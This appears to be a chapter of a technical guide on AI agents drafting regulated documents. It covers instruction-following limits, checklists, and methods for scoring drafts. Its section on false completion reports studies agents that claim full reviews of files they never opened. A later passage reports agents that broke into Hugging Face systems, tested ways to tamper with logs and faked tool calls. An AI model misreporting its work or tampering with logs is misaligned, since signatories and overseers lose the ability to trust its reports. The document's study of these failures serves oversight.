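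Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same difficulty. In July 2026 Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. The rules set the number of words and paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and listed words to include or avoid. Software checked each essay against its rules, and the table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
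|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Some of this decline would occur even if the model followed each rule as reliably as before. If a model follows each rule independently with probability p, it follows all N rules with probability p^N. Claude Sonnet 5's 93.8% at ten rules implies a p of about 99.4%. If p stayed the same, the model would follow all 40 rules in 77% of essays and all 80 in 60%. The actual rates were 23.8% and 0%, so adding rules also made the model less likely to follow each one.

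Conflicting instructions may be part of the reason. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that conflict between instructions increases with their number and helps explain the decline. Regulated documents have such conflicts too, for example when a guideline calls for a comprehensive synopsis but also recommends a page limit.

Eliav's paper has not been peer-reviewed, and most of its rules are about particular words. A model can miss one of 80 specified words without leaving out a study, so 80 is not a general limit on how many requirements a prompt can contain. But the strict measure suits regulated documents better than an average would, because one omission can be a blocking error.

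Reminders help when there are few instructions. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models followed formatting instructions less often when they also had another task to do, with the largest drop for instructions about how to end the answer. Emphasising the instruction and repeating it at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100%, but this became unreliable when there were several instructions.

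### Checklists

Bücheler and colleagues came closest to testing an itemised checklist directly when they used models to generate impact assessments. Their most detailed prompt expanded the four paragraphs of Article 35(7) into 21 required items, including the lawful basis for using the data, how long the organisation would keep it, and the remaining risk. Most models produced their most complete assessments with this prompt. Their drafts also became more alike from run to run. On a scale where 1 means that every run contains the same fields, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.49 with the legal text to 0.77 with the checklist, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The checklist probably named many of the items the evaluation covered, but a compliance team would also give the model a list of the items it plans to check.

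The battery passports must follow a technical format that software can read, but fewer did so when the prompts were more detailed. The share that matched the format's basic schema fell from 98% with the text of the regulation to 5% with the most detailed prompt, which included annotated law and a full template. Only 13 of the 400 passports passed every technical check. A team that adds requirements to a prompt should therefore retest the output's format, even if the content has improved.

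A checklist is more useful if someone also applies it after drafting. Each item should name a fact the document needs, not just a heading. The reviewer then records where each fact is in the source record and where it is in the draft. For the narrative about Dana Reyes, part of the checklist would look like this:

| Required fact | In the bank's file | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Completed deposits | Four, from 4 to 13 May | Present, but one amount is wrong |
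| Attempted transactions | $9,800 on 14 May | Missing |
| Evidence of intent to evade reporting | Question to the teller on 6 May | Missing |
| Occupation | Not in the file | Invented |

The second column shows whether the model left out a fact or nobody had it. If the model receives the checklist before drafting, every item also needs an escape value, such as "not available".

Some of this checking needs no judgement. Software can extract every study number from the source record and list those missing from the draft. It can also run a separate search for each item on the checklist, so that a passage about incident reporting is not ranked against general passages about data sharing.

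Automatic repair is less reliable. Elder and colleagues tested methods that revise an answer after the model has written it. With these methods, the share of instructions followed rose by at most seven percentage points when there were two instructions and four points when there were ten. A reviewer should run the checklist again after any repair, partly because a model that rewrites the whole document may drop something else.

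A checklist helps find missing content only if it includes the relevant requirement. If Purolea had checked its procedures against a list from the same AI agent, it might still not have learned about process validation. Someone who knows the current law has to write the list and update it when the law changes.

### Drafting one section at a time

Drafting section by section keeps the number of instructions in each prompt small. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of how well agents follow instructions, found that performance generally fell as instructions became longer or contained more constraints, and recommended splitting such work into smaller tasks. Eliav's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If 80 rules divided neatly into eight sections of ten, and Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten in 93.8% of sections, it would follow all 80 in about 60% of documents instead of none. This assumes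 the sections are independent.

Kumar and colleagues drafted every agreement section by section with each search method they used, and 21% to 24% of the expected clauses were still missing. They did not compare this with drafting the whole agreement at once, so their results don't show whether dividing the work helped, only that it isn't enough to prevent omissions when the models are small and the search misses evidence.

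Some requirements are also hard to assign to a single section. A page limit applies to the whole document, and an obligation to report data breaches might belong under security, incidents or third parties. If each section's prompt leaves that obligation to another section, the draft will omit it. Sections can also repeat each other, for example by each explaining the drug's mechanism. The person who divides the work should assign each requirement to a named section and keep a short separate list of those that apply to the whole document. After the software joins the sections, a reviewer should check the complete draft against the section assignments and the list.

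## Reporting the work as complete when it is not

An agent can report in its closing message that a draft is complete when the draft still has a blocking error. Such a false completion can arise in different ways, and telling them apart usually requires the agent's log.

### Three drafts with the same gap

Suppose three agents draft the narrative about Dana Reyes, and all three leave out the deposit she attempted on 14 May, which appears only in the teller's notes.

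The first agent cannot open the notes. It says so in its closing message and warns that the narrative may lack some transactions. The draft is unfinished, but this is not a false report of completion, because the compliance officer knows where to look for what is missing.

The second agent opens the notes, so the line about the attempted deposit is in its prompt. It leaves the deposit out anyway and reports that the narrative is complete. This is a false completion caused by an undetected error.

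The third agent's message is also a false completion. The agent reports that it read the whole file, but its log shows that it never opened the notes.

The second and third agents both give the compliance officer a draft without the deposit and a message that the work is complete. Telling them apart requires the list of files the agent had to read, the text each tool returned, the results of any checks the agent ran, and the closing message. If the message contradicts the log, the agent has misreported its work. The log shows what was in the prompt when the model generated the message, but not why the model generated it. Calling a gap "known" therefore means only that the prompt contained evidence of it.

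### The false completion rate

The rate uses only flawed drafts, meaning those with at least one blocking error:

false completion rate = flawed drafts that the agent declares complete ÷ all flawed drafts

Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts and a grader sorts them as follows.

| | Agent declares it complete | Agent does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft has a blocking error | 45 | 15 | 60 |
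| Draft is sound | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The false completion rate is 75%, because the agent declares 45 of the 60 flawed drafts complete. A signatory doesn't yet know which drafts are flawed, and needs to know how likely a draft is to be sound when the agent declares it complete. Of the 83 drafts declared complete, 38 are sound, or 46%. A draft picked at random has a 40% chance of being sound, so the signatory learns very little from the agent's declaration. A message that the work is incomplete is more informative, since 15 of the 17 drafts reported as incomplete have a blocking error.

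If the false completion rate fell to 25%, the agent would declare 15 flawed drafts complete, and 38 of the 53 drafts it declared complete (72%) would be sound. Better drafting would help even if the agent's reports did not improve. If 20 drafts were flawed instead of 60, and the agent declared sound and flawed drafts complete at the original rates, 76 of the 91 drafts it declared complete (84%) would be sound, although the false completion rate would still be 75%.

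An agent could score 0% by never declaring anything complete, so researchers should also report the share of sound drafts it declares complete, which is 95% in this example.

### Agents that claim to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents reported with what they had done. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, each of which ends in a one-page brief. Three of them are a security audit of a billing service, a review of a company's computing infrastructure, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release, each with between 100 and 221 files. In the fourth, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the fifth it plans a software team's work from 519 documents. None of the briefs is a regulated document, but the agent has to condense a large record,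 as it would for a nonclinical summary.

The researchers tested eight commercial models in their makers' own harnesses and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software tasks. Every record fit within the commercial models' limits on prompt length. The researchers instructed the agents to explain the scope of their review and did not pressure them to exaggerate.

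Software then searched each log and counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line that appeared in no other file. This is a generous standard, because one line of a long file is enough. For each incomplete review, a model judge (Claude Opus 4.8) received the agent's final message, its report and the list of untouched files. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read everything.

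| Model | Runs that touched every file (%) | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap (%) | Did not mention it (%) | Claimed a full review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 13.3 | 51.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 | 24.5 | 1.9 | 73.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 73.7 |
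| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0 | 14.9 | 22.4 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.0 | 9.8 | 56.1 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 5.1 | 37.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.0 | 3.8 | 39.7 | 56.4 |
| All models | 32.1 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 52.8 |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it claims a full review or fails to mention the gap, and 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading by this definition. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it did not mention the skipped files in about two thirds of its incomplete reviews. Counting only explicit claims would make it look like the most honest of the twelve models.

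In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave a much better account of one proof review, reporting that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and naming the folder that held most of the unread ones.

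The judge labelled each incomplete review eight times and gave the same label every time for 91.1% of them. When its labels differed, the difference was usually over whether a report had made an explicit claim or only failed to mention the gap. This consistency doesn't show that people would choose the same labels, but the more important fact, which files the agent had touched, came from software rather than the judge.

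The rates apply to demanding tasks. The researchers used large records and nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so an agent with a five-page bank file would probably skip less. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

Smyth and colleagues write that earlier research had found similar reports in tasks that were impossible or had visibly failed. When Guo and colleagues broke tools or removed files, agents concealed the problem and reported success. Advani compared claims of completion with the final state of the test environment and found that some of the claims were false. A third study examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, and inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour it found. The 22.6% does not show how many sessions contained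 an inaccurate self-report.

### What the incomplete reviews missed

To test whether the skipped files mattered, the researchers planted 15 defects in the five records. One was a billing service that stored full card numbers. They recorded in advance which lines an agent would have to read to find each defect. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all of those lines had entered the prompt and 1.8% when they had not.

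Agents that claimed a full review without doing one missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42.0%. Those that admitted skipping files missed the most, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. But a person who reads that an agent skipped most of the proofs has no reason to assume the skipped ones are correct.

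These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, so the ratio of 1.8 does not isolate the effect of skipping files. The difference between 83.2% and 1.8% is more persuasive, because an agent can rarely report a defect it has not read about. In a regulated document, the equivalent failure would be omitting an adverse result because the agent never opened the study report that contained it.

Agents also missed about one in six of the defects they had read. In a separate test, the researchers asked a model to approve a single defective proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. A drafter could do the same with a toxicology study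 that departs from the usual design.

Dividing the reading among several agents helped. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required the main agent to give parts of the work to subagents or forbade it to. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews had misleading reports more often (93.8% instead of 80.7%), but there were fewer incomplete reviews (195 instead of 342), so misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. A team that measured only how often incomplete reviews had misleading reports might abandon a method that reduces the total number of misleading reports.

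### Files that look finished

An agent can also do all the steps and still deliver a file that fails the task. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 210 editing tasks on Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. For each task, a program opened the final file and checked both the requested changes and the parts that should have stayed the same. The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex with written guidance on each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Averaged across the harnesses it was tested in, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the tasks with a single edit but only 23.7% of those that combined several documents.

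The most common failure was what Jiang and colleagues call a "semantic verification gap". The agent produces a file and may even reopen it, but accepts the contents because they look plausible, without checking them against the task. In one example, the agent put typed-in numbers or incorrect formulas in key spreadsheet cells that needed working formulas. Typed-in numbers can look right, but the total won't update when someone changes an input. Jiang and colleagues graded the files but did not record whether agents declared them complete, so their results do not give a false completion rate.

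Some benchmarks measure whether an agent delivers a file separately from how good the file is. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in up to four harnesses on 510 patent tasks. In 60 of them the agent drafts a patent application, and in 40 it replies to an office action, a patent examiner's letter of objections to an application. The researchers counted a task as delivered if, within four attempts, the agent produced something they could grade, and counted the document as usable if it scored at least 80 out of 100 on a rubric.

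| Model and harness | Replies delivered (%) | Replies usable (%) | Applications delivered (%) | Applications usable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 100 | 0 | 100 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 100 | 22.5 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.5 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 |
| MiniMax-M3, Claude Code | 82.5 | 0 | 100 | 28.3 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenClaw | 5.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

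In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delivered all 40 replies, but none was usable. A dashboard that counted delivered files would record no failures. On average, the replies scored 97.5 for completeness but 15.0 for the accuracy of their facts and citations. A partner who skimmed one would find a response to nearly every objection.

A failure to deliver is easier to notice than a false report of completion. GLM-5.3 produced no replies in Claude Code, and Hu and colleagues traced one failure to a tool that returned images to a text-only model. MiniMax-M3 repeatedly wrote that it was about to finalise a comparison of seven patent claims, then reopened its analysis and stopped partway through the fourth claim, leaving an obviously broken file.

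Like DocOps, this benchmark does not count claims that the work is complete. Its prompt for replies to the patent office tells the agent to state which materials are missing, but also to return only the reply, without disclaimers or analysis. An agent that follows both instructions has to list the missing materials in the reply itself, where they may not belong. A separate field for notes to the attorney would avoid this.

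### Why agents report unfinished work as complete

One explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final message, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims a full review. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 essay in which Greenblatt describes agents that oversell incomplete work in pursuit of "apparent success". They also cite an account in which OpenAI attributes its earlier model o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks. This fits the explanation, because harder tasks take more work to do, while claiming to have done them takes no more effort.

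OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Either the remedy was too weak or the reward was not the only cause. Training tasks may also have been so easy that models always finished them, so training never distinguished doing the work from reporting it done.

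Weak self-checking is another possible cause, but it does not explain the false claims of a full review well. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the record claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents had just lost track of a few files, false claims should be most common in nearly complete reviews. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were also no better at disclosing gaps. Weak self-checking is a better explanation for the spreadsheets without formulas and the corrected proofs. It may also explain some misleading reports by agents with subagents, since Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

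The categories in DocOps are weaker evidence about whether an agent checked its work than their name suggests, because DocOps counted them largely from the faults that its programs found in the final files. A missing formula proves that the file is wrong, but the agent may have checked for it and been unable to fix it.

The third explanation is that the harness has no test for completion, so the run ends whenever the model stops calling tools. Smyth and colleagues found that the agent stopped without delivering a review in eight of 200 runs with open-weight models. In some of these, the agent wrote in its final message that work was still under way. The researchers reran all eight, but an office that relied on the harness would have received no review. Nobody has compared the same harness with and without a completion test, however, and the lack of one explains only why a false report reaches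 the user, not why the model writes it.

Measuring how often agents report a full review as partial would help to separate the first two explanations. An agent that merely keeps poor track of its work should sometimes make this mistake, whereas one trained to appear successful should seldom make it. OverclaimBench cannot show how often this happens, because software labelled every review that touched all the files and nobody compared those reviews with the agents' reports. So far, the reward explanation best fits the claims about unopened files, but it is unproven.

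### Itemised reports

The agents in OverclaimBench had to explain the scope of their review, and most of those with incomplete reviews still misled. An open-ended request for an account of the work is therefore not enough. An itemised completion report asks for a separate entry on each file and requirement, which someone can compare with the log. For the narrative about Dana Reyes, part of it could look like this:

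| Item | Agent's entry | What the log or file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Account statement | Read in full | The tool returned every page |
| Teller's notes | Read in full | The agent never opened them |
| Attempted transactions | None found | The notes record one on 14 May |
| Occupation | Not in the file | A search of the file confirms this |

The second row shows that a claim was false, and the third shows what the claim hid. Having to choose between "read in full", "read in part" and "not opened" would also have prevented GPT-5.6 Terra from writing that it had "compiled" a file.

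None of these studies tested an itemised report, so its effect on false completions is unknown. Like any form with required fields, the report needs to allow an answer such as "not done" for every entry. The agent should not be the only source for anything the harness can record. For example, software can fill in the list of opened files from the log.

Even an accurate list of opened files doesn't show how much of each file the model read. In OverclaimBench, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines. The harness should record which pages or lines the tool returned, but a reviewer still has to check whether the draft used them correctly.

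### A separate checker

A checker tests the draft before the harness accepts the agent's claim that the work is complete. Part of the checker can be ordinary software. Jiang and colleagues compared 128 decisions by their checking programs with the judgments of a doctoral student in computer science. The two agreed on 122, and the other six were three false passes and three false failures. The programs also caught 174 of 180 faults that the researchers had planted in correct files. In one false pass, an agent had reordered the slides as requested but also changed the presentation's dimensions, which the program did not check.

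Suppose such a checker examined the 83 drafts that the agent declared complete in the earlier example. If it stopped 40 of the 45 flawed drafts and wrongly stopped two of the 38 sound ones, 36 of the 41 remaining drafts would be sound. The signatory's confidence that a draft declared complete is sound could then rise from 46% to 88%. These catch rates are illustrative. The DocOps programs tested requirements that software can check exactly, such as whether a cell contains a formula, but many blocking errors in a legal brief or toxicology summary require judgement to detect.

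A person or another model can check for those errors, but the checker needs the source record, the requirements and the log. A model that sees only the draft and the closing message cannot tell that the agent never opened a file. *Parthenon Law* also uses release checks, for legal agents. If a draft fails, the harness can return it to the agent with the failed items, but it should limit the number of attempts. If the draft still fails after the last attempt, the harness should mark it as incomplete and pass it to a person. An agent that can retry indefinitely may learn from the rejections how to satisfy the checker without fixing the document.

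The harness should record each tool's output as it arrives and store the record where the agent has no write access. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to game a security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some expected a scorer to inspect their logs and tested ways to tamper with the logs. Smyth and colleagues report that METR's investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs.

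## Scoring a draft against its requirements

A signatory can't tell from a score such as 78% whether the other 22% of a draft is omitted, wrong or invented. To distinguish these errors, a grader needs the correct entry for every required item, including items where the correct entry is a statement that the information is missing. The grader should list these entries before reading any drafts, because someone who has read a fluent draft may mistake its contents for the correct ones.

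### Building the requirement list

To make a requirement list, the grader reads the regulation, form or guideline and writes down each fact the document must contain, one per line. Published criteria often combine several facts. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) graded sections of environmental impact statements. One of its criteria, for a section on Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers the site's location, acreage, technical areas, percentage developed, square footage, structures, and residential or agricultural use. A draft could get six of these right and one wrong, so a requirement list should put each on its own line.

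Some requirements are conditional, as several in ICH's guideline are. The grader removes those whose condition is not met, then searches the source record for each remaining item and marks it in one of three ways:

- Supported: the record states the value. The grader notes the file and page.
- Computed: the record settles the value without stating it. The grader notes the inputs and the calculation or rule.
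- Unsupported: the record neither states nor implies the value. The correct entry is a flagged gap or whatever the form prescribes for missing information.

Part of the list for the report on Dana Reyes would look like this:

| Item | Mark | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deposited on 6 May | Supported (account statement) | $9,400 |
| Attempted deposit on 14 May | Supported (teller's notes) | $9,800, not completed |
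| Total of completed deposits | Computed (sum of four amounts) | $38,200 |
| Occupation | Unsupported | No value, shown as the form directs |

Marking an item as unsupported takes the most care, because the grader has to search the whole record. If the grader overlooks an occupation on an old account application, it will look invented even though the draft copied it correctly. A second person should repeat the search for every item marked unsupported.

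Requirements about form and the use of rules, such as FinCEN's ban on tables in the narrative, have no value to look up. The grader can put these in a second list of yes-or-no questions and divide the number of failures by the number of questions that apply.

### A denominator for each error

A drafter can invent a value for a gap only where there is a gap, and can get a supplied value wrong only by writing something. Each error rate should therefore count only the items on which the error could have happened:

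invention rate = unsupported items with an invented value ÷ all unsupported items

wrong-value rate = supported and computed items written wrongly ÷ supported and computed items written

omission rate = required items absent without notice ÷ all required items

Dividing the number of invented values by the number of items on the form would give a rate that depends on how complete the record is, as well as on the model's behaviour. Suppose a model invents a value for one gap in three. On a 40-item form with six gaps, it would invent two values on average, or 5% of all items. If a fuller record left only two gaps, the rate would fall to about 1.7%, although the model would be just as likely to invent a value for each gap.

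If a model marks an item as missing when the record has the answer, the item counts as a wrong value. Without this rule, a model could avoid every error by flagging all 40 items as gaps. With it, that model would get the six real gaps right and the other 34 items wrong. A blank field counts as an omission only if the form requires an entry or a notice there, and some fields on a suspicious activity report require neither.

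These formulas miss invented facts that don't correspond to any item on the list, such as a fifth deposit that never happened. The grader should therefore also check each factual claim in the draft against the record and report the number of unsupported extra claims separately. The false completion rate also stays separate because it counts whole drafts, not items.

### Two drafts with the same score

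Suppose two models fill in a form with 40 required items, of which 30 are supported, four are computed and six are unsupported. The form requires a notice wherever information is missing.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 supported items | 25 right, 2 wrong, 3 absent | 22 right, 1 wrong, 7 absent |
| 4 computed items | 3 right, 1 wrong | 3 right, 1 wrong |
| 6 unsupported items | 3 flagged, 2 invented, 1 silently blank | 6 flagged |
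| Correct items | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| Invention rate | 2/6 (33%) | 0/6 (0%) |
| Wrong-value rate | 3/31 (9.7%) | 2/27 (7.4%) |
| Omission rate | 4/40 (10%) | 7/40 (17.5%) |

The denominator of Draft A's wrong-value rate is 31 because the model wrote 27 supported and four computed items. The number of correct items is also 31, but only by coincidence. The example assumes that no computed figure is wrong because of a wrong input.

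Draft B is easier to repair than Draft A, unless nobody has time to look up what is missing. A reviewer can use the requirement list to find Draft B's seven empty lines, then look up the values, though its two wrong values must still be checked against the record. In Draft A, the two invented entries look like the other 31 values, so the reviewer has to check all 33 to find them.

One form is too little evidence to judge either model. A model that invented values for 39% of gaps would still invent nothing on about one in twenty forms with six gaps. The grader has to add up the counts over many forms, preferably with different gaps in each.

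### Missing and false values in safety data sheets

Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, used similar rates for the reverse of drafting. Their models read ten finished safety data sheets and copied the contents into a form with 235 fields. The prompt told the models to enter "null" where a sheet lacked the information. The researchers scored each set-up on three measures:

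accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

not-found rate = FN / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

TP is the number of fields the model extracted correctly, and TN is the number it correctly left empty. FN is the number it missed even though the sheet had the information. FP is the number it filled even though the sheet had no information for them, so the false-positive rate corresponds to the invention rate above.

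The table shows five of the 21 set-ups, all of which received the sheets as text. "Reasoning" means the prompt asked for intermediate steps, and "examples" means it included sample answers.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy (%) | Not found (%) | False positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reasoning | 84 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, examples | 79 | 14 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 79 | 16 | 18 |
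| Gemini 1.5 Pro, examples | 79 | 18 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning | 66 | 25 | 28 |

Three set-ups tie at 79%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed less and invented more than Gemini 1.5 Pro with the same kind of prompt. A company that fills gaps by hand might prefer Claude, and one that loads the output straight into a safety database might prefer Gemini. The differences are only three or four percentage points on ten documents, and all these models are now old.

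The scheme has no category for a wrong value. If a sheet gives a concentration of 51% and the model enters 15%, the field is neither missing nor absent from the sheet. The published figures may reflect this problem. For a single set of fields, the formulas give an accuracy between 100% minus the not-found rate and 100% minus the false-positive rate. For the best set-up, that range is 86% to 89%, but the reported accuracy is 84%, a difference the paper does not address. Wrong values might lower accuracy without being counted in either rate. Or Grill and colleagues may have calculated the measures for each section of a sheet and then averaged them.

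### Drafting environmental impact statements

DraftNEPABench tests whether agents can write sections of an environmental impact statement. Most of its authors work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and one works at OpenAI. Nineteen experts who had drafted such statements prepared 102 cases from 22 published statements covering projects such as geothermal development and the disposal of mine waste. The original sections average 1,266 words and six references.

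For each case, an expert wrote an instruction and a grading rubric. The instruction lists the documents used to write the original section, the content and structure the draft needs, and the criteria for success. The rubrics contain more than 350 criteria, which Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted into four groups: structure (whether the required parts are present and in order), clarity (formal, objective writing without speculation), accuracy (the facts of the case), and reference (citations).

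The instructions list the required content, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent knows what the law requires, which was the problem at Purolea. The paper also doesn't describe any cases where evidence was deliberately removed, so the scores are a poor measure of how often an agent invents values to fill gaps.

The researchers tested three models from 2025, each in two set-ups. In the first, retrieval software chose passages from the references and the model wrote the section from them. In the second, the model worked as an agent in its maker's harness: GPT-5 in Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Each set-up produced five drafts per case. Each of the same three models then graded every draft five times on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the paper's combined scores.

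| Set-up | Accuracy | Clarity | Reference | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retrieval | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, retrieval | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retrieval | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |

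Every model scored higher as an agent than with retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about one and a half points overall, mostly from better accuracy and structure. Clarity hardly depended on the set-up, and the retrieval drafts scored above 4 for clarity but below 2 for accuracy, so a reader could not have judged their accuracy from the prose. The reported clarity scores are somewhat too high, however. GPT-5's 4.11 with retrieval is higher than the score from each of the three judges (4.04, 3.95 and 3.46), which is impossible for a simple average. Even the lowest of those three scores is well above GPT-5's accuracy score.

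The judges did not give lower scores to sections that experts expected to take more effort. GPT-5 as judge gave Claude Code an average of 3.31 for the easiest sections and 3.56 for the hardest. Acharya and colleagues suggest that complex tasks may give an agent more structure and context to work with. A team should therefore be wary of assigning an agent only the sections that people find easy.

### What a five-point scale hides

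The rubric defines a score of 2 as "incomplete or contains multiple factual errors". In the example above, Draft A could get a 2 for its three wrong values and two inventions, and Draft B could get a 2 for leaving out seven items. The same score would then cover a draft that needs fact-checking and one that needs more content. A score of 3 likewise covers either moderate omissions or problems with clarity.

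Averages make this worse because they hide how much quality varies between drafts. Claude Code's average accuracy score of 3.47 falls between "partially correct" and "mostly correct", but it could come from many drafts with small faults or from a mixture of excellent and unusable ones. The experts' comments suggest that Codex's output was mixed in this way. They could use some of it directly, but other sections took more work than writing them without AI.

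The five-point scale also has no separate mark for an invented value or a blocking error, so a draft that gives the wrong distance to the nearest home outside the site could lose as many points as one that leaves out the area's typical vegetation. But an expert can use the scale to judge matters that a list of facts does not capture, such as whether the discussion of alternatives is reasonable. It suits those matters better than acreages, which are either right or wrong.

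### How closely the judges matched the experts

To validate the judges, the researchers sampled 25 cases. For each agent and case, they took the draft that the judges scored highest on average, removed the agent's name and gave it to the expert who had written the rubric.

| Agent | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.41 | 4.03 | 3.71 | 4.10 |
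| Codex | 3.05 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.75 | 3.43 |

The experts and all three judges ranked Claude Code first. The paper calls the overall ranking consistent, but the judges placed Codex above Gemini CLI, while the experts placed Gemini CLI above Codex. The experts' preference was only 0.24 points over 25 cases, so it could be chance. The safest reading is that the validation supports Claude Code's first place but doesn't settle the order of the other two.

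For individual drafts, Acharya and colleagues report the mean absolute difference:

MAD = (1/n) Σ |judge's score − expert's score|

Here n is the number of drafts that both graded. The results range from 0.54 to 0.86, depending on the judge and agent. These are large differences on a scale that spans only four points. They exceed the 0.48 gap between Claude Code and Codex in the combined scores, although individual differences can partly cancel out in an average.

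The MAD is not evidence that a judge can tell a good draft from a bad one by the same agent. The experts' scores for Claude Code had a standard deviation of 0.59. If those scores followed a bell curve, a grader who gave every draft the experts' average of 4.10 without reading it would have differed from the experts by about 0.47 on average, less than any of the three judges did. The same calculation gives about 0.52 for Codex and 0.64 for Gemini CLI, again less than every judge. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because this grader knows the experts' average in advance, and some of the judges' difference is consistent strictness that a correction could remove. A correlation between the judges' and experts' scores would directly test whether the judges can tell good drafts from bad ones.

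The study also can't show whether the judges wrongly rejected good drafts, because experts saw only the drafts that the judges rated highest.

The judges also tended to be stricter than the experts on accuracy, partly because some of the original sections contained outdated regulatory information. Agents that searched the web sometimes found newer facts, and the judges marked them down for departing from the original. The researchers had told the experts to accept newer information where appropriate. A requirement list avoids this problem if its correct entries come from the current rules and the source record instead of an old document.

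### Partial credit

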